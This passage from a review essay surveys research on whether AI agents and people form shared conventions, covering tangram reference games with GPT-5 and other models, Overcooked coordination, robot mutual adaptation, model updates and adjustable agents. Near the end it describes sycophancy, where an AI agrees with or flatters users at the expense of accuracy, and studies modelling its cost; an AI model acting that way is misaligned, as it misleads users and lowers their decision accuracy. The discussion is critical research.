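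*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, also from 2025, describes how Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues used rewards instead of human examples. Their models play reference games with other models. The reward for a description is higher if the listener picks the right picture and lower if the description is long. The researchers found that both parts of the reward are necessary. Rewarding success gives the speaker a reason to make sure the listener understands, and penalizing length gives it a reason to shorten descriptions that already work.

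The trained model then described photographs and tangrams to people. During a game, its messages became up to 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by 15%. People also responded faster to it than to a model without this training. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors shortened their descriptions by about 80%, although they started with much longer ones.

The result is encouraging because the model had practised only with other models and still formed conventions with people. Such practice could easily have produced private codes like those of self-play agents. Perhaps it did not because the speaker began with ordinary English, which its human listeners also knew, and shortened it from there. The tangram directors also shortened their descriptions, but they went back to long ones with a newcomer, and a model that has learned to be brief needs to do the same.

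### Partners outside the training range

Critics of adaptive training object that an agent adapts only to the kinds of partner it met in training. In the game with a and b, the copier does very well with partners that stick to one letter but scores almost nothing with one that alternates. Adding more partners may not be enough. When Strouse and colleagues increased the number of training partners from 4 to 32, deliveries with the human proxy rose from 8.4 to 10.6, but 128 partners raised them only to 10.8. They also warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large pool of partners.

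Training can also cover a narrow range of situations. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, note that nearly all research with Overcooked tests agents in the kitchen where they trained. They took several agents that had learned to adapt to a variety of cooks in one kitchen, including ones trained by Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, and tested them in 100 new kitchens, where all of them failed.

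Their own agent practises with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens. It also learns to predict what the game will look like one step later. The next step depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has to learn something about the partner to predict well. Without this prediction task, it did worse with agents from other training runs.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether varied kitchens would be enough on their own, using a simple game in which two players must go to the same one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play with goals in many places coped well with new goal locations. When both the locations and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as the agent that had also practised with varied partners.

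In a trial with 73 people in two of the original Overcooked kitchens, the new agent scored higher than five others, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. People also rated it the most adaptive. Four of the other five had trained in those kitchens, which the new agent had never seen. Its training partners differed from one another in how they acted in the same situation no more than Fictitious Co-Play's did, and less than CoMeDi's. The varied kitchens and the prediction task therefore probably account for most of its lead.

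The researchers could also estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the estimate improved as the game went on. The agent concentrated on finishing one soup when its partner was poorly trained, while with a well-trained partner it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to help. But the agent's internal state reflected general skill more than a partner's particular intentions. Like the tests with half-trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play, these results are better evidence that agents can adjust to ability than that they can adjust to a convention.

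Chirra and colleagues' programs also have limits. One of Fable's cooks considers 17 explanations of its partner's signals, and if the true one is not on the list, more evidence will not help the cook find it. But one of the 17 is that the partner is giving no useful signal, so the program can at least detect that the other explanations have failed. In another of Fable's programs, a cook that has food ready but has never received a signal it can use puts a clean plate on the shared counter. The partner, who can see the recipe, can then serve the right dish and pass it back.

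## Why people and language models fail to form conventions together

The programs that Chirra and colleagues' coding agents wrote could work out a code with programs by other models. Language models do much worse when they play the tangram game with people, although people readily invent names for the figures with each other. Narrow tuning is an obvious possible cause, because developers put these models through a great deal of post-training. But the models may also fail because nothing penalizes long messages, because they and people see the figures differently, or because they reason poorly about their partner.

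### GPT-5 and the tangram figures

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had 109 people play a typed tangram game with either another person or GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can read images, without telling them which. Each pair played 50 rounds, in which the same ten figures came up five times each. In each round, one player described a figure and the other tried to pick it from a grid, with no discussion. Both then saw the correct figure and the one picked, and they swapped roles for the next round. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the people, and its reasoning effort (how much it thinks before answering) was set to low. It also played with copies of itself.

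| Pair | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds | Words per description, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies started almost as badly as the mixed pairs and ended nearly perfect, so the model can learn from a shared history. But their descriptions barely got shorter, going from 58 words to 56, while pairs of people cut theirs from 20 to 6.

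The researchers also measured how much of its wording a pair kept from one description of a figure to the next. They divided the number of words the two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across the two. This overlap started at about 0.23 for both pairs of people and mixed pairs, and rose to 0.43 for pairs of people but only 0.30 for mixed pairs. Copies of GPT-5 ended with about twice the overlap of two people. The measure favours pairs that don't shorten their descriptions, because six words taken straight from an earlier description of 12 score only 0.5. Shortening doesn't explain the lower score of mixed pairs, since they shortened less than two people did and still reused fewer words.

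People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to describe shapes and their positions. Descriptions that used only a comparison made up 68% of those between two people and 5% of those between copies of GPT-5. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a name that the model did not adopt. Directors generally repeated more of the last description of a figure if it had worked. GPT-5 did this when its matcher was a copy of itself, but not when it was a person. Because the players swapped roles, the last description was often the person's, so to repeat it the model would have had to use wording unlike its usual style.

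People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. The extra length may be as much a result of the misunderstandings as a cause, since speakers in other experiments kept their descriptions long when they learned that the listener was making mistakes.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether the model's style was the problem. They wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to compare the figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They adjusted the prompt until games between copies of the model looked like games between people. GPT-5 might first describe a figure as a "leaping dancer" with a diamond head and a raised arm, and by the end call it just "leaping dancer".

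In this trial, 142 people played with another person, with GPT-5 using the ordinary prompt, or with GPT-5 using the new prompt. With the new prompt, descriptions in mixed pairs were no longer than those between two people, and the model reused more of a description that had worked with a person. Accuracy was only marginally higher than with the ordinary prompt (p = 0.04), and both accuracy and word overlap stayed well below those of human pairs. Suspicion that the partner was an AI can't explain all of the remaining gap, because 59% of the people who played with this version of the model thought it was a person.

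Copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were brief, consistent and highly accurate with each other. The researchers conclude that partners need compatible ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's words. But they had refined the prompt in games between copies, and a prompt refined in games with people might have done better.

### Pairs that get worse

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, also found that pairs of a person and a model failed, but so did pairs of two copies of the model. (LVLMs are large vision–language models, which take in both pictures and text.) The task closely follows Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's laboratory game. A director sees 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and describes them one at a time. The matcher has the same 12 pictures and four others, and has to put the right ones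 in the director's order. The two can type to each other freely, and they play four rounds in the same roles. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over the four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | Started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round |
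| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Started lowest of all and did not improve |

In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. A pair loses points for this even if the matcher understands every word. As director, it also added new details to descriptions that had already worked. As matcher, it usually repeated the whole description before placing a basket, where a person would type "ok" or "got it". In one game it kept returning to terms from earlier rounds while the human director tried new ones. Some human matchers asked the model questions at first, then seemed to decide that asking didn't help and stopped.

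Several differences could explain why copies failed at this task and succeeded at Jones and colleagues' task. The most important is probably that the director in the basket game has to keep its place in a list. In the tangram game, the screen marked one figure at a time, so the model could not describe them in the wrong order. The copies in the basket game also began at 92%, so they had little room to improve and much more room to get worse.

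Reasoning may also matter. In follow-up games between copies of GPT-5.2, Zeng and colleagues turned the model's reasoning back on. Accuracy in the last round was 92% with low or medium effort and 100% with high effort, compared with 77% when reasoning was off. The researchers see no sign of growing common ground in these games because accuracy did not rise steadily from round to round, but a pair that already places 11 of the 12 baskets correctly has little room to improve. These results are only a hint, because the researchers ran each variation at most twice and a single misplaced basket changes a game's score by 8 points.

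The follow-up games also paired different models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro began well, but their accuracy fell to 50% by the last round, whichever was the director. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell from 25% to 8%. With the roles reversed, it rose from 33% to 63%. If larger trials confirm this, models would do best with their own copies and badly with other partners, whether people or different models, much as the self-play agents did in Hanabi.

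Even copies of the same model do not always succeed in the tangram game. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (2025), Zhao and Conwell had copies of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play it over six rounds. The models' accuracy stayed between 10% and 30%, while people's rose from 78% to 96%. The directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate, so the matchers may have caused most of the errors.

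### Similar words without a shared history

Two copies of a model may describe a figure in the same words because they are the same model, so high word overlap is poor evidence that they have formed a convention. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, devised a way to check for a convention. They collected games from 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies and compared them with recorded games between 42 pairs of people.

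They then made artificial pairs by combining one player's words from a round with those of a player from a different game who had described the same figure at about the same stage. Suppose Ana and Ben call a figure "the dinosaur" and another pair calls it "the crown". Ana's words match Ben's much better than they match a stranger's, and only her history with Ben can explain the difference. If everybody calls the figure "the dinosaur", the artificial pairs match just as well as the real ones.

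Among people, about one turn in five in a real pair contained wording that both players used. The odds of this were nearly seven times higher than in artificial pairs, whose members had not played together. For copies of GPT-5, the average share of such turns was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones, so playing together had no detectable effect on how similar their wording was.

With scores this close to 100%, the test could not have detected much. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and two long descriptions of the same figure will nearly always share some wording. One description includes a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". A finer measure, based on how much wording the players share, showed a modest difference between real and artificial pairs in the middle rounds. The copies also had little time to form conventions.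 A game ended as soon as a director gave away a figure's label, and each figure came up fewer than two times in an average game, compared with about four for people.

Copies of GPT-5 needed a shared history less here than in Jones and colleagues' game. With reasoning effort set to high, they succeeded in 96% of their early rounds because their descriptions were already detailed enough for any careful reader. At low effort they had started at 56%, and their later success probably came from seeing which descriptions had worked. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5's success declined as games went on, so the growing record of play did not help it and may have interfered.

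Models released well before GPT-5 were also slow to shorten their messages. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in games with four photographs and six rounds. GPT-4 and Claude, as matchers reading human directors' messages, reached 100% accuracy when the photographs were shown only once, at the start. When they had no record of earlier rounds, their accuracy fell slightly as the directors' messages grew shorter. With that record, they could therefore follow a convention that someone else was forming.

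As directors, none of the five models shortened its messages unprompted, and GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer ones as the game went on. When told to be brief, these three used fewer words but kept changing them, so they never settled on names. They behaved like people only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and then keep the wording fixed. Hua and Artzi think the models fail because writing or reading a long message takes a model no effort.

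### Inventing a convention in Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues had models play Cat and Dog from a written description and told them that their score would depend on playing well with independently developed partners. The player called Alice should therefore remove the barrier and take the safe 5 points. Neither long messages nor ways of seeing pictures can explain failures in this game.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning of the light was better than the other and that removing the barrier was safe. It then chose to signal a cat by turning the light on, because acting seemed to go with the first option in the list. GPT-5.2 called the opposite meaning "the natural convention" and guessed wrong, without ever considering quitting for the safe 0.5.

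The researchers put each model in the same position 100 times to see what it usually does. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max turned the light on for both animals. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so any guess is worth 0 on average. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about three quarters of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the best choice in both roles.

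Most of the models had no settled code, so their problem was not that outsiders used a different one. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier only 5% of the time, down from 75%. That would have made sense if the copies shared a code, but GPT-5.2 now turned the light on for both animals, so the light did not distinguish them. Just calling the signals a red and a blue light made the GPT models play it safe more often. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception. It used the same code every time and did well when paired with itself.

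More reasoning does not reliably help. The table shows how often three newer models removed the barrier as Alice:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 improved greatly, but GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed and did far worse than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9, because the model more often relied on a shared convention that did not exist.

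A short instruction worked better. When four models were told to avoid any signal that an equally good one could replace, every pairing of them scored exactly 5. Examples of good play in other games helped much less. The models could evidently find the safe choice once they were prompted to look for arbitrary conventions.

The same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version of the game, where a pair can settle on a code as it goes. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points out of 100 without the instruction. With it, they averaged 50 because they played safe in every round. These copies could form a convention over several rounds, as copies of GPT-5 did with the tangrams, but the models were bad at judging whether a convention already existed.

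### Weighing the four explanations

There is little support for the simplest form of the narrow-tuning explanation, which is that post-training has left these models unable to depart from their own way of describing things. Dierking and colleagues deliberately produced this loss of steerability, but GPT-5 showed little sign of it. A single prompt made its descriptions brief and switched them from shapes to comparisons. If anything, most of the models in Cat and Dog changed their behaviour too easily.

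A subtler version of the explanation is harder to dismiss. The prompt told GPT-5 what style to use, but the model still had to infer its partner's names from how the partner used them. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning often weakens this kind of inference, which may be why a model describes triangles again instead of adopting its partner's "ice skater".

The nearest evidence from a model without ordinary post-training suggests that post-training is not what destroys the ability to form conventions. Vaduguru and colleagues started from a version of Gemma 3 without instruction tuning and trained models to form conventions by rewarding success and brevity. According to Jones and colleagues, the models formed no conventions without that special training. If so, they lacked the ability before any ordinary post-training. But in the trial with people, participants played with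 the version without instruction tuning only on tangrams and with the instruction-tuned version only on photographs, so the trial did not compare Gemma before and after instruction tuning.

Shaikh and colleagues compared a model before and after one stage of post-training, though without a live partner. In emotional-support conversations, Mistral asked follow-up questions in 20% of its messages before preference training and 16% after it, with overlapping margins of error. An effect that small could hardly explain the gap between 93% and 70% in the tangram game.

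The lack of a penalty for length explains long messages well. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, messages grew 7% longer over a game, and when they rewarded only brevity, messages got shorter but listeners understood them less well. But the lack of a penalty can't fully explain why people and models fail to form conventions, because accuracy stayed low even when Jones and colleagues' prompt made GPT-5 as brief as a person. It also doesn't explain why the wording of Wang and colleagues' copies was no closer than that of strangers, since a pair can develop its own descriptions even if they are long.

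If models and people see the figures differently, that would explain why GPT-5 did well with copies of itself and people did well with people, but mixed pairs did not. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, gives slight support for this. Six models that match pictures to text, all simpler than GPT-5, tried to pick a tangram out of 12 from a person's first description of it. They were right 15% to 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people. But the ways models and people see the figures may partly overlap. When Bingham tested two of the six, both versions of OpenAI's CLIP, on a larger set of tangrams, they did slightly worse with those that people find hard to name.

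A shared history can also make up for a difference in how partners see the figures. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), Tan, Prystawski and colleagues gave models and people transcripts of other people's tangram games and asked them to pick out each figure. Models without the relevant earlier messages did much worse than people. With those messages, their accuracy rose dramatically over successive trials. If a model can learn people's names for the figures by reading, then seeing the figures differently should slow a person and a model down but need not stop them from forming conventions.

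The success of Vaduguru and colleagues' models with people fits this explanation and the one about message length equally well. Photographs show things that already have common names. For the tangrams, the researchers first trained the model's image-processing part on people's descriptions of such figures, because the model could not otherwise tell them apart in words. It had therefore learned something about how people see the figures before it learned to be brief. Over a tangram game, messages then became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

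Weak reasoning about the partner best fits the results from Cat and Dog, where a model has to predict how a stranger would read the light. It could also explain why GPT-5.2 added new details to descriptions that its human partner had already understood. But the weakness does not appear in every game. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, a player hints at the partner's target card by showing one of their own cards, sometimes one that looks nothing like the target. The models solved these hints about as well as people and in the same ways. And when the new prompt led GPT-5 to take account of what had worked with a person, accuracy still lagged. Hayler and colleagues say that their experiments do not separate weak reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that no convention exists.

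In the tangram results, accuracy seems to be low mainly because people and models see the shapes differently, and messages seem to be long mainly because nothing discourages models from writing at length. Narrow tuning could still underlie both. Vaduguru and colleagues cite research showing that RLHF makes responses longer, and post-training may also have taught models to prefer exact descriptions of shapes to loose comparisons. Training models toward either style would count as narrow tuning if another style would have worked just as well.

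### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments tested the same model with people before and after post-training, so they cannot show whether narrow tuning causes the failures. A better experiment would start with a base model that can read images and train two copies for the same number of steps, one on descriptions in a single style and the other on descriptions of the same figures by many people who name them differently. The base model and both trained copies would then play with people and with copies of themselves. The base model would need an example game in its prompt to show it the format, as Vaduguru and colleagues' models did.

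The main result would be the partner gap:

partner gap = accuracy with a copy − accuracy with a person.

Accuracy with people alone could be misleading, because almost any training on the game makes a model better at it. Take some invented figures:

| Version | With a copy | With a person | Partner gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Trained on one style | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
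| Trained on many people's descriptions | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

Training on one style raised accuracy with people from 45% to 70%, so comparing accuracy before and after training would make it look harmless. The 25-point gap and the better result from varied training would show that the narrowness of the training caused the harm. If both trained versions had the same large gap, something other than narrowness would have to be the cause.

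The researchers could test the other explanations in the same trial by changing one thing at a time:

| If the main cause is | This change should narrow the gap most |
|---|---|
| Narrow tuning | Training on many people's descriptions |
| No cost for long messages | Penalising length in training |
| Different ways of seeing | Replacing the tangrams with objects that have common names |
| Weak reasoning about the partner | Reminding the model before each turn which descriptions this partner has understood |

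Halfway through, each model should also get a new human partner, as the directors did in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment. A model that has only learned to be brief would not go back to fuller descriptions, and the new partner would make more mistakes.

Researchers could find out what ordinary post-training does by running the same games with a model whose developers publish a copy after each training stage, such as Olmo 3. Current models would also need testing with people, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are well behind models such as GPT-6 Astra.

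## Whether an agent can be both adaptable and predictable

Even if language models learn to form conventions with people, a model that keeps adapting can be hard to plan around, because people need to predict what a partner will do. How hard depends on whether the people are adapting too, and on whether they can tell what makes the model change.

### Two partners and two options

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a or b in every round, and begin with different letters. Let s be the chance that Alice switches after a miss, and t the chance that Bob does. They match in the next round if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

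s(1 − t) + t(1 − s).

The average number of rounds they need is 1 divided by this probability.

| Alice switches after a miss | Bob switches after a miss | Chance of a match next round | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 0 | They never match |
| Never | Always | 1 | 1 |
| Always | Always | 0 | They never match |
| Half the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 2 |
| One time in five | One time in five | 0.32 | 3.1 |
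| Always | One time in five | 0.8 | 1.25 |

If Alice and Bob start with different choices, they never match if both always stay put or if both always switch to the other's last choice. If Bob decides by tossing a coin, the chance of a match is one half whatever Alice does. She does best by always switching if he seldom switches, and by staying put if he usually does.

Adapting therefore helps most when only one side does it at a time, though the two sides can take turns. If only Alice may switch after one miss and only Bob after the next, even two copiers match immediately. Without such an arrangement, an agent has to work out how willing its partner is to switch.

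### Leading or giving way

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) designed a robot that does this. The robot and a person carry a table out of a room, and the robot can face either toward the door or away from it. The researchers assume that facing the door is better because it gives the robot's sensors a clear view. If the two try to turn the table in different directions, it doesn't move.

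The robot assumes that a person who sees it pursuing another plan will switch to that plan with some fixed probability, which the researchers call adaptability. It considers five values, from 0 to 1, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Each refusal makes the higher values less likely. Leaving out a small allowance for random moves, the robot's estimate falls like this:

| Times the person has refused to switch | Estimated chance of switching next time |
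|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 12% |

The robot pushes for the better plan while the person still seems likely enough to follow, and otherwise gives way.

The researchers tested it online with 69 people, who chose moves by clicking buttons and saw the results on video. All of them preferred the worse plan at first. With the adaptive robot, 57% ended up using the better plan, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference in a training round (p = 0.036). A third robot always followed the better plan, so everyone had to switch to it to finish the task. People trusted the adaptive robot more than this third one, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and they were no more satisfied with it.

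An earlier version of the robot assumed that people react only to the previous step. In a pilot with 30 people, the person and the robot kept switching plans back and forth in 23% of the samples. When a person went back to their own plan, the robot wrongly classified this as agreement, because it had just been following that plan. In the main trial, the robot used a memory of three steps, which was enough for it to identify such a person as unwilling to switch.

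Two follow-up trials show what people learn from a robot that gives way. In the first, 43 people repeated the table task. Those who had held out trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% gave way the second time. In the second trial, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. In the hallway, 79% of those who had held out over the table held out again, compared with half of those who had given way. One person explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

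Comments like this one suggest that some of these people had learned the robot's rule and were using it, though others may just have been stubborn. People could predict how the robot would adapt, which made it easier to trust but less able to lead them to a better plan.

In the table task, the table won't move unless the robot gives way to a stubborn partner. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, where only the robot's movements affect the result. A robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the joystick, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from its reward whenever it appeared to pursue a different goal from the person's. In a trial with 51 people, teams did better with this robot than with one that always followed the person's preference, and trust remained high.

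In both tasks the designers knew which plan was better. When a choice is purely a matter of convention, neither option is better, so an agent gains nothing by leading and might as well follow at once. In the hallway trial, the researchers programmed the robot to aim for whichever side the person preferred. For some people, giving way meant breaking a convention they already had. Of those who had given way over the table but not in the hallway, 29% said they were already on the correct side, because people should walk on the right.

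### When an improvement disrupts the team

Developers update their systems, often to make them more accurate, which challenges supporters' assumption that a fixed agent will stay the same once people have learned its habits. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied people who make decisions after seeing an AI system's advice, as in healthcare and criminal justice. To use the advice well, people have to learn when the system tends to be wrong. The researchers found that an update can make the system more accurate but the team less accurate, because what people have learned about the system's errors no longer holds.

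For example, suppose a doctor and an AI system look at 100 scans, 80 showing common conditions and 20 showing rare ones. The old version of the system gets all the common scans right but only half of the rare ones. The doctor, who is right on 90% of either kind without help, has learned to accept the system's advice on common scans and judge the rare ones alone. The new version gets every rare scan right but makes five mistakes on common ones.

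| | System alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90 right | 98 right |
| New version, doctor keeps the old habit | 95 right | 93 right |
| New version, doctor accepts all its advice | 95 right | 95 right |

The update makes the system five points better but the team five points worse. Part of the team's loss goes away once the doctor learns to accept all the advice. The rest remains because the doctor knew where to expect the old version's mistakes, while the new version's mistakes, though fewer, are scattered among scans where the doctor can't tell that the system needs checking.

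Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty to training for new mistakes:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right.

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible with what people have learned, but usually less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes fitting the update to each user to improve this trade-off, with uneven results. In one set of tests, the same version of the method improved the trade-off by 72% for one type of user and worsened it by 21% for another.

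A person who changes how they push a table can connect the robot's response to their own action. But nothing the user does causes an update, so if an assistant starts making different mistakes after one, the user has nothing to connect the change to and may not notice it until it has done some harm.

### Behaviour that people can see and set

If people can see how an agent is set to behave, they may not need to learn its behavior by trial and error. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) tested this in Overcooked. The researchers trained a single agent to follow adjustable settings for jobs such as putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. In each practice game, the agent's reward for doing each job itself was set at random, sometimes below zero, and the agent could see these settings. It therefore learned to work in many different ways, depending on the settings.

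In a trial with 59 people, the adjustable agent, with all its settings at neutral, scored higher with a human partner than a self-play agent did in four of the five kitchens. Making the agent adjustable did not make it a worse partner, probably because practising with many versions of itself had much the same effect as practising with varied partners.

A second trial, with 116 people, compared three conditions. In the first, people chose the agent's settings themselves. In the second, they saw the settings but couldn't change them, and in the third, they played without seeing any settings. In the last two conditions, the researchers chose the settings at random for each person and kept them constant. After each round, people rated the agent on a 21-point scale.

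After adjusting for score, people rated the agent 1.8 points more predictable when they could see the settings than when they couldn't, even though its behaviour was equally fixed in both cases. Keeping an agent's behaviour constant is therefore not enough to make it predictable, at least over a few short rounds.

Letting people choose the agent's settings, rather than only see them, added almost nothing to its predictability (0.01 points). But people rated the agent about 0.9 points more effective and 0.8 points more enjoyable when they could choose its settings. When they could pick a partner for the last round, they mostly picked the agent whose settings they could choose. They also judged the agent more harshly when it seemed to depart from settings they had chosen themselves.

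In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner, similar to the Hanabi players' preference for a rule-based bot. People may also have liked having a job to themselves, and after so few rounds they could hardly have known which settings scored best.

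### A fixed rule for changing behaviour

These results suggest distinguishing agents whose actions are predictable from agents whose rule for changing their actions is predictable. An assistant that always writes the month first has predictable actions. Another assistant might write the month first until a user writes the day first, then switch for that user. Its date format would vary between users, but anyone who knew the rule could predict what it would write for them. The best-liked agents in Mayer and colleagues' target game had a fixed rule of this kind for giving way.

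AI companies' published specifications combine fixed and adjustable behaviour in a similar way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. It gives every instruction a level of authority, depending partly on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and the model should follow the higher authority when instructions conflict. The behaviour itself falls into three groups:

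- **Hard rules** that neither users nor developers can override, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb.
- **Defaults that only an explicit instruction can change**, such as truthfulness and objectivity.
- **Defaults that can also shift with the context**, such as tone and style.

OpenAI gives its models defaults partly so that people can predict what a model will do without writing out instructions each time. It wants models to depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed, so that any change is open, and says these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Most of the conventions discussed so far, such as the order of a date or the name for a figure, seem to belong with tone and style rather than with truthfulness and objectivity. A user who writes 25/12 shouldn't have to explain that the day comes first.

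Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also combines a few hard constraints with defaults that businesses and users can adjust within limits. It relies more on the model's judgement than on detailed rules. That may help in situations nobody foresaw, but it also makes the model's behaviour harder for users to predict.

A specification describes intended behaviour, and models don't always follow it. OpenAI usually writes its specification to describe the behaviour it is aiming for up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training can fall behind the document or teach something inconsistent with it. Most users are also unlikely to read it. In McDonald and Gonzalez's trial, people could see the settings on the screen throughout, which is a much more direct way to show them what to expect.

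### Adapting too much

An agent that always gives way is predictable, but it can be a poor partner. In language models, this fault is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Lewis's definition of a convention helps show where adapting should stop. If a user writes dates with the day first, the assistant loses nothing by doing the same, because either order works when both sides use it. If the user has the wrong day for a flight, the assistant should correct the error, because the departure date doesn't depend on what the two of them agree on. OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy among its models' defaults, and according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how the models should handle false or unsupported premises.

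Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model how agreement can do harm. In their model, a person who feels confident ignores the AI system's advice. An unsure person follows it with probability r, which is the share of confident cases in which the system agreed with them. When the person is unsure, the team's accuracy is therefore

r × system's accuracy + (1 − r) × person's accuracy.

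Suppose a person is right half the time when unsure:

| System | Agrees when the person is confident | Right when the person is unsure | Team right when the person is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 95% | 40% | 40.5% |
| Independent | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Agreeable only when the person is confident | 95% | 80% | 78.5% |

The agreeable system makes the team perform worse than the person alone, because the person comes to trust it on cases where they don't need help and then gets poor advice when they need it.

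Amin and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated people sorting photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. They based the simulated people's mistakes and confidence on 4,644 judgements by real annotators, who were generally better with the objects than with the dogs.

| Adviser | Adviser alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% |
| Trained to agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
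| Trained to be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary training for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialists, using whichever is more confident | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The pair of specialists did best when teamed with simulated people, but the team was less accurate than the pair alone. The simulated people kept to their own judgement whenever they were confident, even when they were wrong. No real people took part in these decisions, so the results depend on the model's assumption about how people extend trust.

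The researchers also prove a theorem about using one model for both aims, and conclude that "one model is not enough". As a simplified example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ. Its loss on agreeing with people is θ², which is lowest at 0, and its loss on helping them is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Moving θ slightly towards 0 improves agreement, but each unit of improvement raises the loss on helping by (1 − θ)/θ units. That increase is 1 when θ is 0.5, 9 when θ is 0.1 and 99 when θ is 0.01. The theorem shows that the increase grows without limit in this way as a model approaches the best one for agreement, provided that the two aims continue to conflict.

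A rising cost per unit doesn't by itself mean a large total loss. For that, the researchers prove that using two specialists instead of one model reduces the loss by at least

½ × κ × μ × p(1 − p) × D².

Here κ is twice the person's accuracy when confident, minus 1, μ is the steepness of the losses, p is the share of cases where the person is confident, and D is the distance between the two specialists' settings. In the simplified case, where the person is always right when confident and there are equal numbers of both kinds of case, the gain is ½ × 1 × 2 × ¼ × 1 = 0.25, which equals the loss from a single model settling on 0.5. If the specialists' settings were half as far apart, the gain would be a quarter as large.

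The proofs cover a simple kind of model, with one set of weights and a smooth, bowl-shaped loss for each aim. They also assume that the best weights for the two aims differ, which rules out a model flexible enough to recognise which kind of case it has and respond accordingly. In one of the researchers' simulations, the right way to weigh an applicant's grades and test scores depends on which of two groups the applicant is in. The single model receives only the grades and scores, while the pair of specialists also receives the group. A single model that received the group too, and could weigh the grades and scores differently for each group, could have served both aims.

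The theorem therefore shows that one fixed way of responding cannot serve two conflicting aims, but a single agent might still serve both by varying how it responds. To a person using them, the pair of specialists would seem like a single adviser that follows a rule about when to agree. Large language models can also behave differently in different contexts. For example, Dierking and colleagues' recognition training restored steerability and left the default behavior mostly in place.

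### Where the trade-off remains

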